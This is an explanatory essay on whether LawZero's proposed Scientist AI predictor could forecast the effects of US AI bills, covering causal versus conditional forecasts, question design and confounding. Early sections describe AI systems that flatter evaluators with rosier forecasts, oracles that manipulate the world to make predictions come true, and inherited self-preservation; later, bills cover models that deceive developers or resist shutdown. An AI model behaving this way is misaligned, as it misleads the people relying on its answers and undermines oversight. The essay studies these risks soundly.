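# Forecasting the effects of AI regulation with a non-agentic predictor

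## What a non-agentic predictor is and which forecasts it could give

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that the statement is true. It isn't trained to bring about any outcome, such as finishing a task or pleasing a user. The main design of this kind is Scientist AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal that June, is trying to build it. Scientist AI's designers want it mostly for scientific research and for checking the actions of other AI systems. They mention forecasting the effects of a law only in passing, as another possible use.

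Forecasts of each bill's effects could help legislators, because much of what they hear about AI risk comes as a single number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. Suppose a legislator believes the 10% and has three bills to vote on. One caps the computation a developer may use to train a model, one requires a licence for AI systems that act on their own, and one pauses the training of more capable models. To use invented numbers, the cap might lower the risk to 6%, the licence might lower it to 9%, and the pause might raise it to 11% because the work would move somewhere with laxer rules. The order might also be the reverse. The 10% estimate is compatible with either order, so the legislator can't use it to decide how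 to vote.

The precautionary principle, which Bengio and colleagues invoke in the 2025 proposal, is to proceed carefully when a harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. A legislator who already wants to be careful can't use it to choose among the three bills either.

### Why anyone would want a predictor without goals

Developers usually train a chatbot to continue human-written text, then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both stages can give the model goals that no designer specified, which they call implicit agency. By imitating people, the model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for approval encourage flattery. A policy forecaster trained to please could give a rosier forecast of a regulation's effects to a committee that favours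 regulation than to one that doesn't.

Earlier researchers had thought of building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a problem with the obvious way of training one. If the developer rewards the system for the accuracy of all its future predictions, the system can score better by making the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup side who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

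Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this through a rule called consequence-invariance. The developer trains the system to explain a fixed body of past data and must not reward it for what its answers cause. The system can still learn to predict consequences.

The other big change is to the training data, which a process called contextualisation sorts into two classes before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems count as facts about the world. Nearly everything else is labelled as a communication act, which records that a particular source made a particular claim at a particular time. If a trade association writes that licensing would drive start-ups abroad, the system takes as fact only that the association wrote it. It estimates whether start-ups would leave by weighing the claim against everything else it has seen. A thousand copies of the same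 press release should then count mainly as evidence about the people who issued it.

The core component, which the designers call the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05, a figure that illustrates the format and isn't a result from a working system. This is a probability of rain, unlike the probabilities an ordinary language model produces internally, which are for the words likely to come next. A query can also include context, in the form "given x, how probable is y?", and that context could include a policy.

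*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (March 2026), divides agency into three parts: what a system is able to do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. It proposes restricting the first two and maximizing the third. Its examples of questions for such a system include whether a given policy would decrease carbon emissions, which is about the closest LawZero's published material comes to forecasting the effects of AI regulation. The 2025 proposal names three main uses (a tool for scientists, a guardrail on AI agents, and a safer way to research smarter AI), and advising legislators isn't among them. Bengio now also plans an agentic version, which would choose actions by using the Predictor to forecast which of them would reach a goal, whereas a policy forecast leaves the choice to the legislature.

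### What exists as of late 2026

The Predictor is still mostly theory, though it has substantial funding. The 2025 proposal contains no equations. The 2026 paper on the Predictor supplies the mathematics, including a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if a list of assumptions holds. It gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm. According to LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the experiments to test the assumptions are proposals.

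In April, Bengio said LawZero would first release its data-processing pipeline, then either build a small guardrail or make one by fine-tuning (further training) an existing open model. He described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero trains models of under 10 billion parameters from scratch by the new method and compares them with ordinary models of the same size and data. In the other, it fine-tunes a larger existing model, which gives a more capable system but loses the mathematical guarantee. The team had already found that most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. That makes it hard to show that the new method doesn't reduce capability.

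LawZero started with about $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Bengio thinks that a proof of concept will cost hundreds of millions and that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. According to the most recent report on a prototype, Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (10 November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail.

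A guardrail has to predict whether one proposed action, about to be taken, would cause harm. Predicting what a compute cap would do over ten years is much harder. The experiments Bengio described measure honesty, deception and general capability, not the accuracy of policy forecasts.

### Three forecasts that sound alike

The question "What is the risk if we pass this bill?" can have several meanings, and their answers can differ widely.

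This commuter takes the bus to work, except after oversleeping, when they take a taxi. Over 100 mornings, they oversleep 10 times and arrive late on 4 of those 10. On the 90 mornings they take the bus, they arrive late 9 times. They are late on 13 of the 100 mornings, so the **unconditional forecast** of being late is 13%. This forecast is made without assuming which transport they take. It is written P(Y), where Y is the outcome.

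The commuter was late on 4 out of 10 taxi mornings, so the **conditional forecast** is 40%, written P(Y | X), where X is taking the taxi. On bus mornings the figure is 10%. Someone who reads these two numbers as advice would conclude that taxis make people late.

The commuter deciding how to travel instead needs to know the chance of being late if they choose a taxi, whatever kind of morning it is. Suppose they would be late by taxi on 4 of the 10 overslept mornings and 3 of the other 90. The **causal forecast** for the taxi is then 7%, written P(Y | do(X)), where "do" marks an action that someone takes deliberately. If they would be late by bus on 9 of the 10 overslept mornings and 9 of the other 90, the causal forecast for the bus is 18%. Taking the taxi therefore more than halves the risk. The conditional figures pointed the other way because oversleeping is a confounder, meaning that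 it leads to both taking the taxi and being late.

Each morning the commuter takes one option or the other. The option not taken is the **counterfactual branch**, and nobody sees how it would have turned out. This is tolerable for a commuter, who can alternate over many mornings, but a country goes through 2027 only once.

For AI regulation, the survey figure of 10% is an unconditional forecast. A conditional forecast gives the risk in futures where a legislature happens to adopt a compute cap, and these may differ from other futures in many ways besides the cap. The legislator wants two causal forecasts of the risk, one with the cap and one without, and the difference between them. A "policy forecast" here means any forecast of an outcome under a stated policy, whether conditional or causal.

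### How to score a probability

Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, since rain on one day doesn't show that a 5% forecast of rain was wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the statements they rate 5% likely, about one in twenty comes true, and likewise at every other probability.

The usual score for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the Montreal forecast:

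dry day: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025; rainy day: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief, at least on ordinary questions where the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If the chance of rain really is 5%, a forecaster who says 0.05 will average a penalty of 0.0475 over many such days. One who rounds down to 0 averages 0.05, and one who hedges at 0.5 averages 0.25.

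Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who looks up how often it rains in Montreal and gives that figure every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The policy equivalent is a system that answers 10% for each of the cap, the licence and the pause. Scoring a forecast also requires an outcome to compare it with, so forecasts of what a rejected bill would have done can't be scored.

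### Honest, and possibly wrong

An AI company that forecasts the effect of a compute cap is forecasting its own costs, and a campaign group that has spent years calling for a pause isn't neutral about pauses. Their forecasts can be biased even if neither lies. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that every organisation tends towards groupthink, that people want to feel good about their work, and that he is no exception. He contrasted this with a climate model, which gives the same answer whether or not people then do something stupid with it. A Predictor that met LawZero's specification would have no revenue to protect and no members to keep happy, which is the case for consulting it where interested parties disagree.

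One gap in this case is that people still build the predictor and choose its training data and its prior (the starting assumptions, before any evidence). Bengio and colleagues require both to be neutral, and their safety proof doesn't cover a developer who deliberately biases either one. Bengio also argues publicly for AI regulation and international treaties on AI, so an opponent of a bill could reasonably ask to inspect the training data before accepting LawZero's forecast of the bill's effects.

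An honest Predictor can still be wrong, even with clean data. Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that the answers depend on the data and the model and never on what the answers would bring about. The Predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining the prior with the evidence. The posterior can be wrong if the evidence is thin, the prior is bad or the model leaves out something important, and limited computing power makes the approximation imperfect. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the published summary of a November 2025 talk (Bengio, 2025), makes the stronger claim that such a system may withhold information but won't lie, and that people can trust it when it is highly confident. The later paper supports the part about lying better than the part about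 confidence, since a system can follow its evidence faithfully and still be confidently wrong.

Forecasts about AI policy are likely to contain unintentional errors, because nobody has data from a decade under a compute cap. Bengio concedes that the training data on politics and society would consist almost entirely of things people said, with very few verified facts. He expects the system to give probabilities well away from 0 and 1 when it lacks knowledge, along with an interval showing how far to trust each number. This works well for a guardrail, because doubt is a reason to block an action. But a legislator who hears "40% with the cap, 40% without, wide interval" may well take the 40% as an alarm, when the forecast means that the system can't tell what difference the cap would make.

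Whether such a system could help make law therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether any predictor, with or without goals, can forecast the causal effects of a specific bill better than an informed guess. The second is whether anyone can establish that the forecasts are good when the rejected option leaves no outcome to score and the worst outcome could happen only once. The third is whether a legislator who received a sound forecast of 6% with the cap and 10% without it would understand it, believe it and vote differently because of it.

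## Stating a compute cap, an agent licence or a pause as a question

Under a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the Commerce Secretary could halt one company's work on one AI model for 45 days. Some campaigners want every country to stop training more capable models until developers can show that the models are safe. People call both a pause. A forecaster asked how "a pause" would change the risk of catastrophe could answer about either one, and the two answers might be very different. Caps and licences are ambiguous in the same way. Whoever writes the question has to specify the policy, what would happen without it, which outcome counts and by what date, and whether the forecaster should assume a particular response from other companies and governments or estimate it.

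### A template from prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi need this precision in every contract, because somebody has to decide who won the bet. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) asks for the same precision about AI disasters. He wants AI forecasters with access to developers' internal records to estimate the chance of disaster, and a high estimate to trigger government oversight. Each estimate would have to specify five things, which the right-hand column below adapts to a law.

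| Component | Abaluck's example | For a question about a law |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to outside programmers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Congress enacts a particular version of a bill by a set date |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | Any harm the law is meant to prevent, with a threshold |
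| Horizon | By 1 June 2029 | A date that gives the law time to take effect |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world | Also worldwide, since the work may move abroad |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor | Any AI model contributed, including models the law doesn't cover |

A but-for cause is one without which the incident wouldn't have happened. Abaluck ties the outcome to one named model, which makes sense for a question about releasing that model but would be a mistake in a question about a law. Suppose a cap stops American companies from training a dangerous model and a company elsewhere trains it instead. If the question counts only disasters caused by models subject to the cap, the forecast will make the cap look like a success.

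The template also produces only one probability, and a legislator needs a second one for the case where Congress does nothing. Developers would still face existing rules in that case, and a forecast that ignores them will exaggerate what a new bill would add. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has also given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

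### The bills before Congress

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), none of which is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs".

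The SAFE draft came out on 2 December 2026 and MONITOR a day later, according to press releases republished by Targeted News Service. The sponsors were still asking for comments on SAFE in November, when the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Bills change, so a bill's name isn't precise enough to serve as the condition. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep.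 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan's latest revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so a forecast of "the FRONTIER Act" made in August is about a different version of the bill from one made in December.

### A compute cap

The figure that comes up most often in American AI law is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, counting the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model. It appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, and in California's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces. In both it is a coverage threshold. A company may train a model as large as it likes, but above that size it has extra duties. The nearest thing to a cap in the three bills is SAFE's reference to inputs, since computation is one, and the draft would leave the limit to the regulator. A question about a cap therefore has to supply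 its own number:

> Congress passes a law by 31 December 2027 forbidding any company doing business in the United States from training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The ban starts on 1 July 2028, with fines of $10 million a day. The forecaster must estimate whether other countries copy it. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2032, an incident to which any AI model substantially contributed kills at least 1 million people worldwide? What is the probability if Congress passes no law on frontier AI by the end of 2027?

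The forecast for a compute cap depends heavily on where the cap is set. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that would change most forecasts for a cap of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms. It also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of those advanced the frontier.

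A cap at 10^26 would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models exactly as it did. If the cap lowers the risk, it must do so by affecting larger models, whether Anthropic's or a competitor's, or models that companies would otherwise train later. The forecast with the cap should therefore move closer to the forecast without it, at least for the first few years.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. An honest predictor that weighed every published estimate fairly could therefore still have wrongly concluded that the cap would stop certain models, because the facts needed to correct the error were held inside the company.

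Algorithmic progress also wears away a fixed cap. Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every year, which is an invented rate. A model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations in 2027 would then take, in 2030:

8 × 10^26 × (1/2)³ = 10^26

The cap would block that model for three years and then allow it. To keep blocking it, the legislature would have to halve the cap every year. The July FRONTIER text lets the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it. A 2025 bill with the same threshold required a joint resolution of Congress for any change to the definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A cap with either amendment rule would probably weaken over time, and companies that couldn't train bigger models would have more reason to look for better algorithms.

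The forecast could be quite different for a cap on a company's total research computation. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a limit on each training run leaves a company free to do thousands of smaller experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by limiting the share of a company's computation that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

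A share can mislead too, because 20% of a larger total may be more than 66% of a smaller one. Having 3.3 times as many chips would cancel out the cut in the example. Enforcement is also uncertain, because companies would log how many hours their chips spent on each job, but somebody would have to decide which jobs counted as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think their basic method couldn't verify a slowdown if companies were determined to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A forecaster would need to know which kind of auditing the law required.

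### An agent licence

MONITOR is the closest of the three bills to a licensing law, but it would license models. An agent is usually a model plus software that lets it take actions, such as sending emails or running programs, and the same model can power a chatbot and an agent. (The FRONTIER Act has licences as well. They are for the organisations that audit developers.) A question about agent licensing needs its own definition of an agent:

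> By 31 December 2027, Congress forbids anyone to sell or use in the United States an AI system that can work on a computer for more than an hour without a person approving its steps, unless the Commerce Department has licensed it. The department must refuse a licence to any system that resists shutdown in government tests. The law covers foreign and downloadable systems and use inside the company that built the system. It takes effect on 1 July 2028 and carries fines of $1 million a day. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2030, an AI system that can work for more than an hour without such approval, licensed or not, causes more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident anywhere in the world? What is the probability if Congress passes no law on frontier AI by the end of 2027?

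The words "even inside the company that built it" may be the most important part of the question. If a developer uses agents to do its own AI research, a rule that applies only on release won't cover those agents until the research is done. SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal use and before release, whereas MONITOR's approval comes before release.

The rule for refusing a licence matters nearly as much. If the department approves every applicant, the licence only adds paperwork. Foreign developers are harder to regulate, because an American court can fine a foreign company that has American customers but can't do much about one that posts a model online for anyone to download. In that case, the forecaster would have to guess how many users would break the law and how many the government would catch.

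MONITOR could have only a small effect, because much of what it requires might happen without it. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. If developers already wait for government approval before release, the law's effect is to prevent a president from dropping that practice. That might make almost no difference in 2027 but matter a lot by 2030.

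The damage threshold comes from the July FRONTIER text, which defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Its definition of property excludes losses in share value, so an agent that crashed the stock market wouldn't count. The threshold in Abaluck's example is a million deaths. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give 6% for the first threshold and 0.5% for the second, and a newspaper could call either figure "the risk of AI catastrophe".

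### A pause

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the best-specified pause in the bills. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. A final order could be renewed only after a new finding of danger. Each order would have to include the conditions for lifting it, and a company that violated one could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

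These orders apply only to models above the 10^26 threshold. On Kaplan's figures, the Secretary couldn't have used one to stop most of the Claude models released in 2026. An order also names one developer, which leaves its competitors free to carry on. A general pause needs a separate question, here with a lower limit:

> From 1 July 2027, the United States forbids every developer doing business there to start or continue any training run that takes a model above 10^25 operations in total. The ban lasts 12 months, with fines of $10 million a day. The forecaster must estimate whether other countries join. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2033, an incident to which any AI model substantially contributed kills at least 1 million people anywhere in the world? What is the probability if the United States imposes no such ban?

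The end date of the question can change the answer as much as the length of the pause does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous kind of AI would arrive at the start of 2029 and bring a 2% chance of catastrophe each year from then on. The pause delays its arrival by a year and does nothing else.

| | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by the end of 2029 | 2% | 0% |
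| Risk by the end of 2033 | 9.6% | 7.8% |

On the earlier date the pause removes all of the risk, and on the later one it removes about a fifth. If safety researchers used the extra year to halve the annual risk, the 2033 figure with the pause would fall to 3.9%. If companies spent the year buying chips and then trained much larger models the day the ban ended, the pause might delay the risk by less than a year or even raise it. Both sides of the public argument about pauses rely on claims like these, and specifying a "12-month pause" doesn't determine whether they are true.

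The answer would change again if China joined. A forecaster can give separate figures for a pause with China and one without, but a legislator who controls only the American vote also needs to know how likely China is to join because of that vote.

Some proposals end a pause when a condition is met instead of on a date. Kaplan recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in November. Each company would promise not to train a model below a given pretraining loss (roughly, how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training) until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because it applies to the result of training. But pretraining loss misses whatever the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and code. The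 predictor would also have to forecast how long such a pause would last. It might be three months or ten years, depending on how fast monitoring improves and who decides that it is good enough.

SAFE's bounds on the growth of capabilities would work as a slowdown, and the main difficulty is choosing how to measure that growth. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024. On another measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, the acceleration was 40% and came in October 2024. If a rule had barred capabilities from growing faster than before 2024, the size of the violation would have differed greatly between the two measures. The problem may be getting worse. In November, METR, the nonprofit that produces the task-length measure,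 reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Outcomes that arrive sooner

Nobody will be able to score the catastrophe forecasts for years. Abaluck proposes that the same forecasters answer questions in the same format about things that happen more often, such as model release dates, security incidents short of disaster and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Each of the three policies has intermediate outcomes like these.

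| Policy | Intermediate question | What would settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | How many training runs above 10^25 operations will developers report for 2029? | Audited logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose | A developer may split one run into several |
| Agent licence | How many serious incidents involving AI agents will occur in 2029? | Reports to regulators, plus an independent count | The law changes how many incidents people report |
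| Pause | When will any developer, anywhere, release a model 10 points above the best Epoch Capabilities Index score of 1 July 2027? | Epoch AI's published scores | The index may become less reliable |

The July FRONTIER text would make developers report loss of control of a model, theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Reported incidents would probably rise in the first year even if the law prevented some, because companies had started reporting them. A fair comparison needs incidents to be counted the same way with and without the law. The question should also count incidents by the date they happened, because reporting deadlines differ. New York's law gives developers 72 hours and California's deadline varies with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

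For a pause, the obvious intermediate outcome, the number of new American models, is almost useless because a ban on training reduces it more or less by definition. A legislator learns more from the release date in the table because it covers foreign developers and whatever American companies do after the ban ends.

Much of the best evidence is private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computation. Anthropic expects these figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow down, so they are good candidates for questions about a pause. But a company that publishes its own figures also decides how the question resolves, and outside checks have limits. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence on how far AI is speeding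 up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. A question that depends on such evidence should therefore name an outside judge with access to it, and forecasters would have to accept a ruling they couldn't fully check.

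### Whether a bill supplies enough detail

Abaluck does not ask for forecasts of what a regulation would do. He accepts that they would be more relevant to decisions than his own conditional forecasts, but thinks they would be "highly dependent on the details of the regulatory solution". He writes that a forecast of the danger if development continues can show that some action is needed, but not which action.

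The July FRONTIER text gives many details. Its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, and it sets the fines and the length of emergency orders. But it leaves much of what would reduce risk to officials, who would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. Auditors would propose their own tests and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about that. SAFE's growth limit has no number until the regulator picks one. Most of SAFE's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, by which time the models would have changed.

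So Abaluck is right that the answer depends on details, and right that a bill doesn't contain all of them. That still isn't a good reason to give up on the forecast, because a forecaster can average over the missing ones. Suppose the risk is 10% without a bill. With it, there is a 30% chance that officials write strict rules, which would bring the risk to 5%, and a 70% chance that they write weak ones, which would bring it to 9%. The forecast for the bill is then:

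0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 9% = 7.8%

The parts are more useful than the total because the legislator can see from them that weak rules would achieve a fifth of what strict ones would. It might therefore be worth writing the strict rules into the bill. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because the forecaster has to predict the behaviour of officials as well as of the AI.

Abaluck's example already contains a fair amount of regulatory detail, since its condition lists the safeguards that OpenAI fails to adopt, including training GPT-7 to refuse dangerous biology requests and checking the identity of customers who make high-risk ones. Changing "without" to "with" in the condition would give a second forecast to compare with the first. The difference between the two could still reflect a confounder, such as how careful the company is in general.

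## Why risk given a policy is not the effect of the policy

In 2026 an employee of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, role-played a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on frontier training. The employee asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI-caused event was to do more than $1 billion of damage, both if the United States legislated a pause before the end of the year and if it didn't. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude put the probability at about 62% with a pause and about 8% without one.

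The 62% mostly reflects the shock that would bring about a pause, so the gap doesn't show that pausing makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely. Opus 5 gave a pause law a 1.5% chance of passing because, according to its written rationale, the president and Congress were so opposed to one that only a sudden shock could change their minds within weeks. It described a future with a pause as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and a shock that large would also make a billion-dollar disaster likely.

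This is sensible as a conditional forecast, and FutureSearch blames the question rather than the model. An insurer who heard that Congress had just banned frontier training would be right to expect more claims. The legislator is in a different position, because voting for the pause wouldn't cause the shock.

An honest predictor can still have this problem. If LawZero's Predictor interpreted "given a pause" in the ordinary sense of probability theory, its honest answer could be much like Opus 5's. To help the legislator, it would have to use its causal models to estimate the effect of imposing a pause.

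### The same pattern in 100,000 futures

A toy model with invented numbers reproduces the pattern. Suppose a shock has a 5% chance of happening. Congress passes a pause 24% of the time after a shock and 0.3% of the time otherwise. After a shock, the chance of a later disaster is 75% with a pause and 85% without. If there is no shock, it is 4% with a pause and 5% without. Out of 100,000 futures:

| | Futures | Later disasters | Risk |
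|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 1,200 | 900 | 75% |
| Shock, no pause | 3,800 | 3,230 | 85% |
| No shock, pause | 285 | 11 | 4% |
| No shock, no pause | 94,715 | 4,736 | 5% |

The conditional forecasts come from adding up the futures with a pause and the futures without one:

with a pause: (900 + 11) / (1,200 + 285) = 61%

without a pause: (3,230 + 4,736) / (3,800 + 94,715) = 8%

The pause lowers risk both after a shock and when there is no shock, yet overall risk is much higher in the futures with a pause. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because about 81% of the futures with a pause also had a shock, compared with 4% of the futures without a pause.

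For the causal forecasts, imagine imposing the pause on all 100,000 futures, and then on none of them:

pause everywhere: (5,000 × 75% + 95,000 × 4%) / 100,000 = 7.6%

pause nowhere: (5,000 × 85% + 95,000 × 5%) / 100,000 = 9.0%

In this model the pause cuts the risk by about a sixth, but a real pause might not. Suppose that when there is no shock, a pause raises the risk from 5% to 6%, perhaps because research moves to less careful developers. The conditional forecasts barely change, to 62% and 8%, but the causal forecast for the pause rises to 9.5%, so the pause is harmful in this version. Opus 5's two numbers fit both versions equally well, so nobody could use them to decide whether to vote for the pause.

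### The adjustment formula

The calculation above is an instance of a general formula. Write x for the policy, y for the disaster and z for the background, which here is either "shock" or "no shock". The conditional forecast averages the risk over the backgrounds, weighting each by how common it is among futures with that policy:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x), summed over z

For the pause, this is 0.75 × 0.808 + 0.04 × 0.192 = 0.61. The causal forecast is also an average over backgrounds, but in futures where somebody has imposed the policy:

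P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Two substitutions turn this into something a forecaster can calculate. Imposing a pause can't change whether a shock has already happened, so P(z | do(x)) is just P(z). And if shocks are the only thing that connects the passing of a pause with disasters for reasons other than the pause's own effect, then among futures with the same background it makes no difference whether Congress came to the pause by itself or somebody imposed it. P(y | do(x), z) therefore equals P(y | x, z), and the result is the adjustment formula:

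P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

Compared with the conditional forecast, only the weights have changed. The weight on a shock falls from 81% to 5%.

*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states the conditions for this using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The policy must not influence any variable in z. The variables in z must also block every "back-door path", which is a chain of arrows between policy and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the policy. In the toy model the only such path is pause ← shock → disaster, and including the shock in z blocks it. The formula also requires each policy option to have some chance of occurring in every background, since otherwise P(y | x, z) is undefined for some z.

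### Building a causal forecast out of conditional ones

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reported a proposal to use this idea on a large scale. He had asked people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, whether one could simply instruct an AI to answer the causal question. They weren't excited, but pointed out that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts. A forecaster could list the things that might confound the answer, forecast the outcome separately for every combination of them, and see whether it still changes when only the policy does.

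Ten yes-or-no variables have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. To apply the adjustment formula, the forecaster would need the probability of each combination and the risk in it with and without the policy, which comes to 3,072 numbers. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask people for that many, whereas an AI would just cost a bit more to run. *The shared world model behind every forecast* puts the cost of FutureSearch's benchmark agents at about a dollar per forecast, so the forecasts for each bill would cost about $3,000. The same article traces the ambition to forecast this way back to 1966, when two researchers at RAND drew up grids of how each future event would change the probability of the others. The bottleneck was the time experts needed to fill in the grids by hand.

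Alexander adds that at least one company already does something similar, but that "there are no studies of how well it works". The institute is testing forecasters on a strategy game, where it can replay the same situation with a different choice. In 2022, the blogger Dynomight described a version for betting markets in *Prediction market does not imply causation* and advised readers not to use it. The forecaster has to include every variable that influences both the policy and the outcome, and leave out everything that the policy influences. Dynomight considers this usually hard and sometimes impossible.

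In the toy model, a forecaster who leaves even a few shocks out of the list of confounders can wrongly conclude that a pause raises risk. Suppose the forecaster lists "an AI incident that kills people", but near misses and thefts of model weights could also move Congress. If the listed variable covers four out of five shocks, with no false alarms, the formula gives a risk of 38% with the pause and 9% without. Even if it covers 99 out of 100, the formula gives 10.2% with the pause and 9.0% without, so the pause still appears to raise the risk. Pauses are so rare without a shock that the few missed shocks account for a noticeable share of the apparently calm futures with a pause.

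A statistician can't adjust for a confounder that nobody has measured, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains. An AI forecaster is slightly less limited, because it can assign probabilities to a variable without having data on it. But it still has to include the variable in its model, and some important confounders may be secrets inside AI companies or intelligence agencies.

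The predictor also has to use the variables it is given. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested this on four AI models that forecast time series and accept a planned input, such as a price schedule or a dose. Bai proves that even an ideal predictor of observational data will give an association as the answer to a what-if question, unless it conditions on variables that block the back-door paths. The experiments used synthetic data with known effects. When Bai hid the confounder, all four models' answers included its influence. Supplying the confounder should have reduced the resulting error to zero, but 58% of it remained in the best model, and another model's error rose slightly.

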